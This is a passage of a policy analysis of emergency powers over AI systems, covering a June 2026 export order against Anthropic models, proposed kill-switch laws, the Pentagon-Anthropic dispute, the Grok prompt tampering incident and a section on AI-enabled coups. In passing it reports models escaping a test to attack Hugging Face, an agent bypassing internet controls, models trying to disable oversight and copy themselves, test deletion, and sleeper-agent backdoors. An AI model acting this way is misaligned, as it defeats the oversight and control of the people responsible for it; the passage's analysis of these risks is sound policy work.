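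L2BEAT is not fully impartial, because it wrote the rating standard that led Arbitrum to raise its threshold. It also claims that no attack on keyholders has yet succeeded against a security council. This may be true of rollups, but it isn't true of blockchain councils generally.

### What happened when an attacker captured a council

In the theft from Drift described earlier, the attacker took control of the council itself by obtaining two of its five members' signatures. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to this low threshold and the lack of further safeguards.

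A 2-of-5 rule could have been reasonable for a pause. If two signatures had been enough only to stop trading, and removing the withdrawal limits had required four, the same attack would have caused an outage instead of a theft. An attacker could still have demanded payment to end the outage, but the other three members could have refused while they replaced the compromised keys.

Drift did pause, but almost two and a half hours after the attack began. According to Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026), the attack took $295 million and left assets worth about $3.8 million in the protocol, although a separate insurance fund of about $20 million was untouched. Drift now plans to delay sensitive administrative actions so that people have time to detect and stop a bad one. It should exempt pausing from that delay, since its pause in April already came too late.

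## Who can order an AI system stopped, and how could that power be misused?

Most of the strongest AI models run on computers that their developers own or rent, and customers use the models over the internet. A developer can stop such a model by refusing to answer requests. American law has no procedure specifically for ordering a developer to do this, so when the government wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it used an export law.

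### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public that month. Fable is a limited version of Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic had shared with only a few customers because of fears about hacking. On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI.

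Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models completely late that night. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) explains that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but they lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would make another order like this less disruptive but also easier to issue, since fewer voters would notice.

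The government's stated reason was national security. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. A foreign intelligence service that has already found a flaw still knows about it after losing access to the model. This is a good reason to act quickly, but a weaker reason for a ban based on nationality, since American criminals can misuse the same model.

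Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that a government might need such a power. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order came in a letter, and Anthropic acted on it the same day. The export control law also exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that other federal agencies' decisions face.

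On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, CNA reports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic reportedly also accepted commitments covering its future models, although the parts of its announcement and Lutnick's post that CNA quotes mention no terms.

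### What a pause is worth to the person who can end it

No American law required Anthropic to get Fable approved before selling it, yet eighteen days after the order, a cabinet member described his department's approval of it. If the commitments did extend to future models, the government used a pause on two products to gain some control over products that did not exist yet and that nobody could have called an emergency.

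A company may accept such terms even if it thinks the order is unlawful. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer $20 million a day, a court takes 60 days to rule, and the developer can't recover its losses. Even if it is certain to win, it will lose $1.2 billion by then, so it does better to accept any conditions that cost less. If a judge could suspend the order after five days, the developer would lose only $100 million and would have reason to refuse any conditions that cost more than that. A quick first hearing therefore limits the government's leverage more than a sound final judgment does.

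Partly lifting the order gave officials another kind of leverage. Permission to use a model is valuable while it is unavailable to everyone else, so an official who grants exemptions can reward friends. There is a reasonable argument for giving a powerful hacking tool to defenders first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get it, but officials should then publish the criteria for choosing the defenders. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The government did not need to issue an order, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate after watching Anthropic lose its two best products overnight.

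None of this proves that the government acted in bad faith. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. That invites suspicion, but it is not evidence of what the Commerce Department intended. The order ended in under three weeks, while some American emergencies have lasted for decades. The danger is that an official with worse motives could have followed the same steps.

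### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated power to order AI systems stopped. According to the press release announcing it, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

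The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft of 13 July, would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop their models and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

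The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The president can dismiss all four officials. The secretary wouldn't need the agreement of the two being consulted, so only one or two officials would have to agree to an order, depending on whether the cybersecurity director could refuse.

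To issue an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has happened outside structured testing. Covered incidents would include unintended system behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, and a system hiding its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it. They would also include a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

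That last definition is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but nobody would call that an emergency. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over a deleted test. But if most large developers have had some qualifying incident, the secretary can still choose which of them to investigate and threaten. A rival or a foreign state could also create the trigger by tricking a model into causing serious damage, knowing that the government could then take the model away from everyone who depends on it.

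The trigger is also too narrow for the cases that inspired it. Lieu and Moran cite the June order and an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency points out that the July incident might not have activated the bill's emergency power, because it began during an evaluation. The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the models are attacking other people's computers. The June case is harder to fit, because the government was worried about what the models could do, and the trigger requires an incident.

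The bill wouldn't repeal the export law either. If a secretary of homeland security couldn't show that a covered incident had occurred, the Commerce Department could send another letter. As with the emergency panels described earlier, officials can avoid the safeguards on one route by using another that lacks them.

### Appealing against an order and ending it

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill does not settle whether the court could suspend the order during the review. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing. At that rate, a company with the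 minimum revenue of $500 million a year from the system would owe that full amount in 25 days.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't require the secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, but has no deadline for the report, and Congress doesn't get to vote on whether the order should continue. These limits are weak by the standards of the constitutions discussed earlier, such as South Africa's and Poland's, which make it harder for a government to prolong a state of emergency.

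The secretary would also have to update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the person who holds the emergency power would also decide how many companies it applies to. Some updating is sensible because computing gets cheaper, and the bill lists factors for the secretary to consider, including the burden on small firms.

### When stopping becomes changing

Under the bill, an emergency order may require the company to stop the model from answering, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or uses, or shut it down. The company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, so it can restart exactly the same model after a shutdown.

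A separate list covers abilities that the secretary should consider requiring companies to build, such as disabling a single capability or moving services to an earlier version of the model. These measures do more than pause a system, because customers keep using one that works differently. Anadolu Agency assumes that an emergency order could require them. The bill allows that reading, since an order can require any proportionate action and the four named actions are only examples.

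Disabling one capability can do much less harm than a shutdown. If a model has started helping people break into banks' computers, switching off its hacking ability lets schools and hospitals keep using the rest. But the power to order this also gives an official a say in how a product works, and the official could use it to remove a model's ability to discuss a scandal or help people organise a protest. A court would probably strike down such an order, but perhaps not before an election. Returning to an earlier version may bring back faults that the developer has since repaired.

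The public would notice a shutdown at once, but users might take weeks to notice a change in what a model refuses to do. The bill reduces this risk by requiring companies, as far as practicable, to tell users about an order and how it may affect them. Another safeguard would be to let the official order only a stop, and let the developer offer a narrower measure instead. The official could then accept a restriction on hacking that the developer proposed, but couldn't design one on political speech.

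Suspending accounts penalizes users, even if it is only a pause for the company. The secretary could identify accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law or the developer's terms of service, which is a much lower standard than the one for issuing the order. Suspensions would still have to be proportionate, but only the company can appeal under the bill, and it may have little reason to spend money defending a customer the government dislikes.

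### California's proposal

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that included a kill-switch requirement. In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to introduce such a requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies completed their report on 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

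Under California's proposal, state officials could order a model stopped if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) explains that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

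This design is better than the federal bill's in most respects. Officials could act before anyone had died, and the early court hearing would reduce their leverage over the company. However, somebody still has to decide when the danger has passed, and an official who fears blame for a disaster will be slow to declare it over. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. If the legislature also gave that office the power to issue orders, the office would be reviewing its own decisions.

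An imminent threat is also harder to prove than a past incident, and much of the evidence would come from the developer. The report proposes licensed outside auditors who would test models and give the state their unredacted findings. Developers now hire their own auditors, and Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with their clients. The report therefore suggests that officials might assign the auditors. This would make the evidence more independent of the companies, but the auditors would rely more on the state, which would need their findings to justify an order.

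The recommendations have no legal force. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent testing, but its response, as quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, does not mention the shutdown power.

### The European Commission and the US Senate

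The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 is an ordinary enforcement power under the act, not strictly an emergency one. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the case. This resembles the bargain Anthropic reportedly made in June, except that a formal decision records the terms and the EU's courts can review it. A developer under threat of a ban may still promise more than the law requires, but others can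 at least find out what it promised.

| Power | Who decides | Finding needed | Outside review | How the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 (lifted) | Commerce Department | Threat to national security | Very limited | The department lifts it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland security secretary, after consulting others | A covered incident has occurred | Federal appeals court | No expiry date or stated duty to lift it |
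| California's report (proposed) | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Court, which can suspend the order | Officials lift it when the imminent danger has passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | EU courts | No expiry date |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. In September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Anews reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

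In effect, Kennedy needed all 100 senators to agree, and one refusal created a deadlock. The attempt to pass the bill without a vote failed, but the bill could still go through committee and a normal vote. The Kill Switch Act also has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that Congress had reached no consensus on AI law in general. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three shutdown proposals from California and Congress, none of them enacted.

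### When developers stop themselves

Kennedy's bill would leave the power to stop a system with the companies, which had just begun to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier types of training for several weeks.

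In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed controls on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

In each case the company declared its own emergency, chose what to stop and set the conditions for starting again. This arrangement carries little risk of blackmail, because a company that pauses its own training mostly harms itself. But a paused company loses money every day while its rivals advance, so it has a strong reason to decide early that its new safeguards work, and nobody outside has to agree. A voluntary pause would be more convincing if the company published its conditions for resuming when the pause began and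 asked an outside evaluator to confirm that it had met them.

### Do governments need the power at all?

No law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system, as supporters of the Kill Switch Act say. But Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June, so at least one developer had the ability without a legal duty. A legal duty matters more for companies that have never tested their ability to shut a system down. California's report calls for developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is stronger than the federal bill's requirement to maintain the ability.

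Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. This makes a working off switch more important but also limits what it can do, because if a model has copied itself elsewhere, the developer can turn off only the original. Developers also can't turn off the copies that other people run of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that his bill as written would not affect these models, according to an article on his office's website.

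Speed is also a weaker argument for the power than it seems, because the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and a fast-moving attack would probably be over by then. California's report recommends cutting the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says they are far more likely to misuse it or create new problems. His doubt is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but less so when a developer knows about a continuing danger and refuses to act, which is the situation California wants to address.

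Thierer also fears that companies will meet the legal minimum for safety and stop competing to do better, and that American developers will fall behind Chinese ones outside the law's reach. The bill isn't limited to American companies, so it could cover a Chinese service with enough revenue. But an order against such a service would be difficult to enforce, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. His concern about free speech is more relevant to the government's power to shut down AI systems. Many people use AI models to find information and write, so shutting one down can silence them as well as protect them. In 2010 Congress dropped a proposed emergency power over the internet, partly because of similar fears.

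Paul objected to how many products would need a switch, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this problem by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, although it could still cover a large company that builds medical software on a covered model. Neither Paul's objection nor Thierer's worry about a legal minimum is a reason to let officials stop models without limits. A country could require working switches, as Kennedy proposes, without giving the government any power to use them. In a poll cited by Lieu's office, 86 per cent of voters supported requiring the ability to shut models down. As the office describes it, the question did not cover who should give the order.

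Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of an AI catastrophe could get officials used to invoking emergency powers before there is an actual emergency. He writes mainly about state governors and proposes limits on these powers, starting with an objective trigger for invoking them.

The House bill partly meets that test. Other people can check whether ten deaths occurred, but they may never agree on whether a model pursued an unintended goal. California's standard of an imminent catastrophe depends even more on judgement, which is unavoidable if officials are to act before anyone is hurt. Legislators could match the length of the order to the quality of the evidence. An official relying on a forecast might stop a model for three days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge found enough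 evidence to extend it. An incident with confirmed deaths could justify a longer first period. The developer would then know how long it had to resist pressure from officials, who would find it much harder to extract promises about future models.

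## How could emergency routes around AI change controls be abused?

AI change controls are the approvals people need before altering a model's weights, instructions, safeguards or permitted uses. Bypassing them can be worth more than being able to shut a model down, because an altered model keeps working for whoever altered it. Several rules already let officials skip approvals for AI systems when they say there isn't time to get them.

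### Waivers for AI approvals

The table lists four such clauses. The second comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how American agencies use AI.

| Rule | What officials can skip | Who can skip it | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Review by three senior officials before the military develops or fields an autonomous weapon | The deputy secretary of defense, if there is an urgent military need | None stated | No public record required |
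| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing before use | The agency's chief AI officer | None fixed | Report to OMB and a public summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Permission from a court or independent authority before police use live face recognition in public | The police, in an urgent case | They must ask for permission within 24 hours | Regulators learn of each use |
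| EU AI Act, Article 46 | The safety assessment of a high-risk system before its use | A national regulator, or in urgent cases the police or civil protection service, which must then ask the regulator | Until the assessment is complete | The regulator tells the European Commission and other member states |

The European clauses keep the ordinary approver in charge. If a court refuses permission for an urgent face search, the police must stop at once and delete the results. An officer who invents an emergency therefore gains about a day, but that is long enough to identify a protester, and the officer can still remember the name after the result is deleted. Article 46 works in a similar way, but it matters only once the assessment it postpones is compulsory for that system.

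When there is an urgent need, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary's approval replace the three normally required. The deputy secretary can't waive the legal review, but the directive doesn't say that a waiver ends once the need has passed. Congress separately requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, which gives legislators a chance to ask about waivers.

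An OMB waiver doesn't require an emergency. The chief AI officer has to find in writing that a safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so the public summary is the main protection against careless waivers. The OMB rules don't apply to national security systems, and the EU act exempts military and national security uses, which are the uses that would matter most to someone trying to seize power.

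Some AI companies have written exceptions into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

This exception to a voluntary commitment differs from an emergency power because nobody has to declare an emergency, and the company could rewrite the whole policy anyway. But the company that would profit from the exception also decides whether its conditions are met. If several rivals have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

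### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the permitted uses of an AI model against its developer's wishes. The facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the court describes most of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without a human decision. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the military did with Claude or block it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance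 and lethal autonomous warfare.

A contract is a 2-of-2 rule, so either side can block a change to it. The usual way out of such a deadlock is to end the contract, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the government or anyone connected with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that it was essential.

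The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, soldiers' lives could have depended on whether someone at Anthropic answered the phone and agreed.

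Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people much. Both sides had a serious point, and Congress had not settled the matter.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. As of February 2026, its latest extension ran to September of that year. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the president can make a company fill government orders before anyone else's. Officials use this power regularly, but it wouldn't have helped Hegseth, who wanted different terms rather than faster service.

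The act also lets the president require a company to accept contracts, and lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government has made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain. Much depends on whether the government is asking for something the company already sells.

If the Pentagon wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that an unrestricted Claude would be a new product, because it offered no such version to anyone. The act doesn't clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

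Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a model with different weights looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The Pentagon would have a stronger legal case than the FBI, which relied on a weaker law. But forcing a developer to retrain a model might also violate its right to free speech, if courts decide that developers express their values through how they train models.

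The uncertainty gave Hegseth leverage. Disobeying an order under the act is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply first and then ask a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis of the act treats the government's arguments fairly.

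### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

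One of these, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, contains an emergency override. An agency must normally give a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before excluding it. If the head of the agency decides that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and complete the missing steps later. The same official therefore declares the emergency and uses the power it unlocks. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on 3 June, three months after it took effect.

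The Pentagon argued that it couldn't wait because Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The United States was in an active conflict, and a failure could have cost lives. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once it was running on military systems. A deployed model doesn't change, and a new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests first. The government dropped that argument and said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

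That danger is harder to rule out, since tests can miss a hidden fault, but it is less urgent because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. An organisation may need time to replace a supplier it distrusts, so the six-month phase-out doesn't prove that officials were insincere. But they could have used a few weeks of that time to let Anthropic answer. On 4 March, one day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

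The Pentagon also lost an independent check. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under the older of the two laws. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with the company. He said this was because a reorganisation had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. Even if that was the only reason, one party to the dispute certified that the other was dangerous.

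### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The table draws on Lin's order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

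| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | FASCSA, passed in 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Failure to follow required procedures | Serious, and no urgency excused the lack of notice | Harmless error |
| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
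| Result | Permanently blocked | In force |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit thought FASCSA covered a company that makes a system less dependable, even if the company is not an enemy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

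Lin described what appear to be the same incidents differently. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An employee had questioned a military use of Claude, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use. These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic was an immediate danger, but the Pentagon's longer-term worry remains that a supplier with its own moral limits might one day refuse.

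Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes that argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to skip the steps that would have let Anthropic correct mistakes about its technology.

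In April, the D.C. Circuit said that deciding what is urgent enough to shorten the procedures was a difficult question. The September ruling accepted the immediate exclusion. If courts treat missing notice as harmless, officials risk very little by wrongly claiming urgency, which makes the emergency procedure more attractive than the ordinary one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court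 would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

While that request is pending, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts under FASCSA, but the California ruling continues to block the wider measures. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The Pentagon failed to override Anthropic's controls, since it didn't get Claude on its own terms, but the pressure may have worked better on other companies. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Trade associations also told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

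### Grok: a bypass without an emergency

People can also get around AI change controls by ignoring them. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects.

xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised. It had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and the person responsible had circumvented the company's review of changes to the instructions. xAI did not name that person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

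This is xAI's own account, but it is enough to show that a written review rule doesn't protect a system if one person can bypass it, as apparently happened here. The change also reached users across X within hours, and whoever made it didn't have to persuade or train a large staff.

Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. If Grok had described one party's policies a little more warmly than another's, users might have taken weeks to become suspicious, and longer to prove it. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot such a change if the published version is the one the company uses, but it doesn't reveal a bias trained into the weights.

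### From an emergency to an altered AI system

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed many other people to cooperate, and the paper argues that AI systems could replace those people, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader, had secret loyalties, or gave a few people abilities that nobody else had.

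An emergency override could be one way to reach that position. In four steps, a leader might:

1. declare an emergency;
2. reduce the number of people who have to approve changes to an AI system;
3. have the system's instructions or loyalties altered;
4. use the altered system to prolong the emergency.

No government is known to have carried out this whole sequence. There is good evidence that the first two steps can happen, partial evidence for the third, and only conjecture for the fourth.

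Declaring an emergency is the easiest part of abusing an emergency route, as Weimar and South Korea showed. An AI company or ministry could also find a convincing reason to hurry, such as a foreign rival about to overtake it or hackers who had found a weakness in the model. Either could be true, so a colleague who objected would risk looking irresponsible.

Reducing the number of approvers is harder if software enforces the rule. A president can suspend a regulation by decree, but somebody with technical access still has to cooperate to get around a missing digital signature. In many organisations, though, the approval rule exists only on paper, and the people who enforce it report to the person who wants it waived. The Pentagon's change of risk assessor shows how easily an independent approval can disappear during a dispute, although it doesn't show that anyone there was planning to seize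 power.

The third step depends on how deeply the leader wants to change the system. The Grok incident shows that changing instructions can be quick. Giving a model a lasting loyalty would normally mean retraining it, which takes longer, involves more people and leaves more evidence. But such a loyalty might be harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden behaviour into language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. This was an experiment, so it is only weak evidence of whether conspirators could do the same to a model that a whole government uses.

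For the last step, the altered system would need an important role in government. If it summarised intelligence for ministers, it could exaggerate threats slightly in each report so that every renewal of the emergency looked justified. It could also help officials monitor opponents, or do work that civil servants had refused to do. This is conjecture, but it would worsen a problem that Ackerman saw even without AI, which is that the executive controls the evidence.

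Such a system still couldn't cast legislators' votes or stop them from getting information elsewhere, and a court could rule the emergency unlawful. A leader would also need people to hold buildings and make arrests, at least until machines could do that work. The danger therefore depends more on how many jobs a model has taken over from people who might have refused than on how intelligent it is.

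### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, and a single refusal would stop it. If each official independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten officials, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. With three, it is about 86 per cent.

The calculation overstates how much protection people provide, because officials often obey or refuse together and many plots can survive a few refusals. German judges and civil servants, for example, mostly obeyed in 1933. But soldiers' hesitation did help defeat martial law in Seoul, and an AI system that replaced them would hesitate only if someone had trained or instructed it to.

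AI systems could provide some of the missing refusals. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a thousand copies will usually react to an order in the same way, unlike a thousand officials. Suppose a model's training makes it 90 per cent likely to refuse to help with a coup. If all the copies decide alike, there is still a 10 per cent chance that they all obey, about 17 times the chance that all 100 officials would. If someone removes the refusal from the model, it disappears from every copy that receives the change.

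A single good change to the model can also help defenders because it reaches every copy, whereas a human organisation would have to persuade its staff one at a time. Whether AI makes abuse easier therefore depends on who controls the changes and how quickly they spread.

Changes to Grok spread almost at once. Claude's military versions changed more slowly because cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it. That delay would have given them time to find a malicious change made at Anthropic, but it would also have delayed an urgent repair. It would not have protected against someone who controlled the Pentagon's own tests.

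Using models from several suppliers also helps. If three models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of obeying, and the plot needs all three, the chance that they all obey is 0.1 per cent. The benefit shrinks if one authority can make every supplier accept the same terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Those terms exclude unlawful uses, but if suppliers can't see how the military uses their models, the department is the first to judge what is lawful.

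### Safeguards and what they cost in a real emergency

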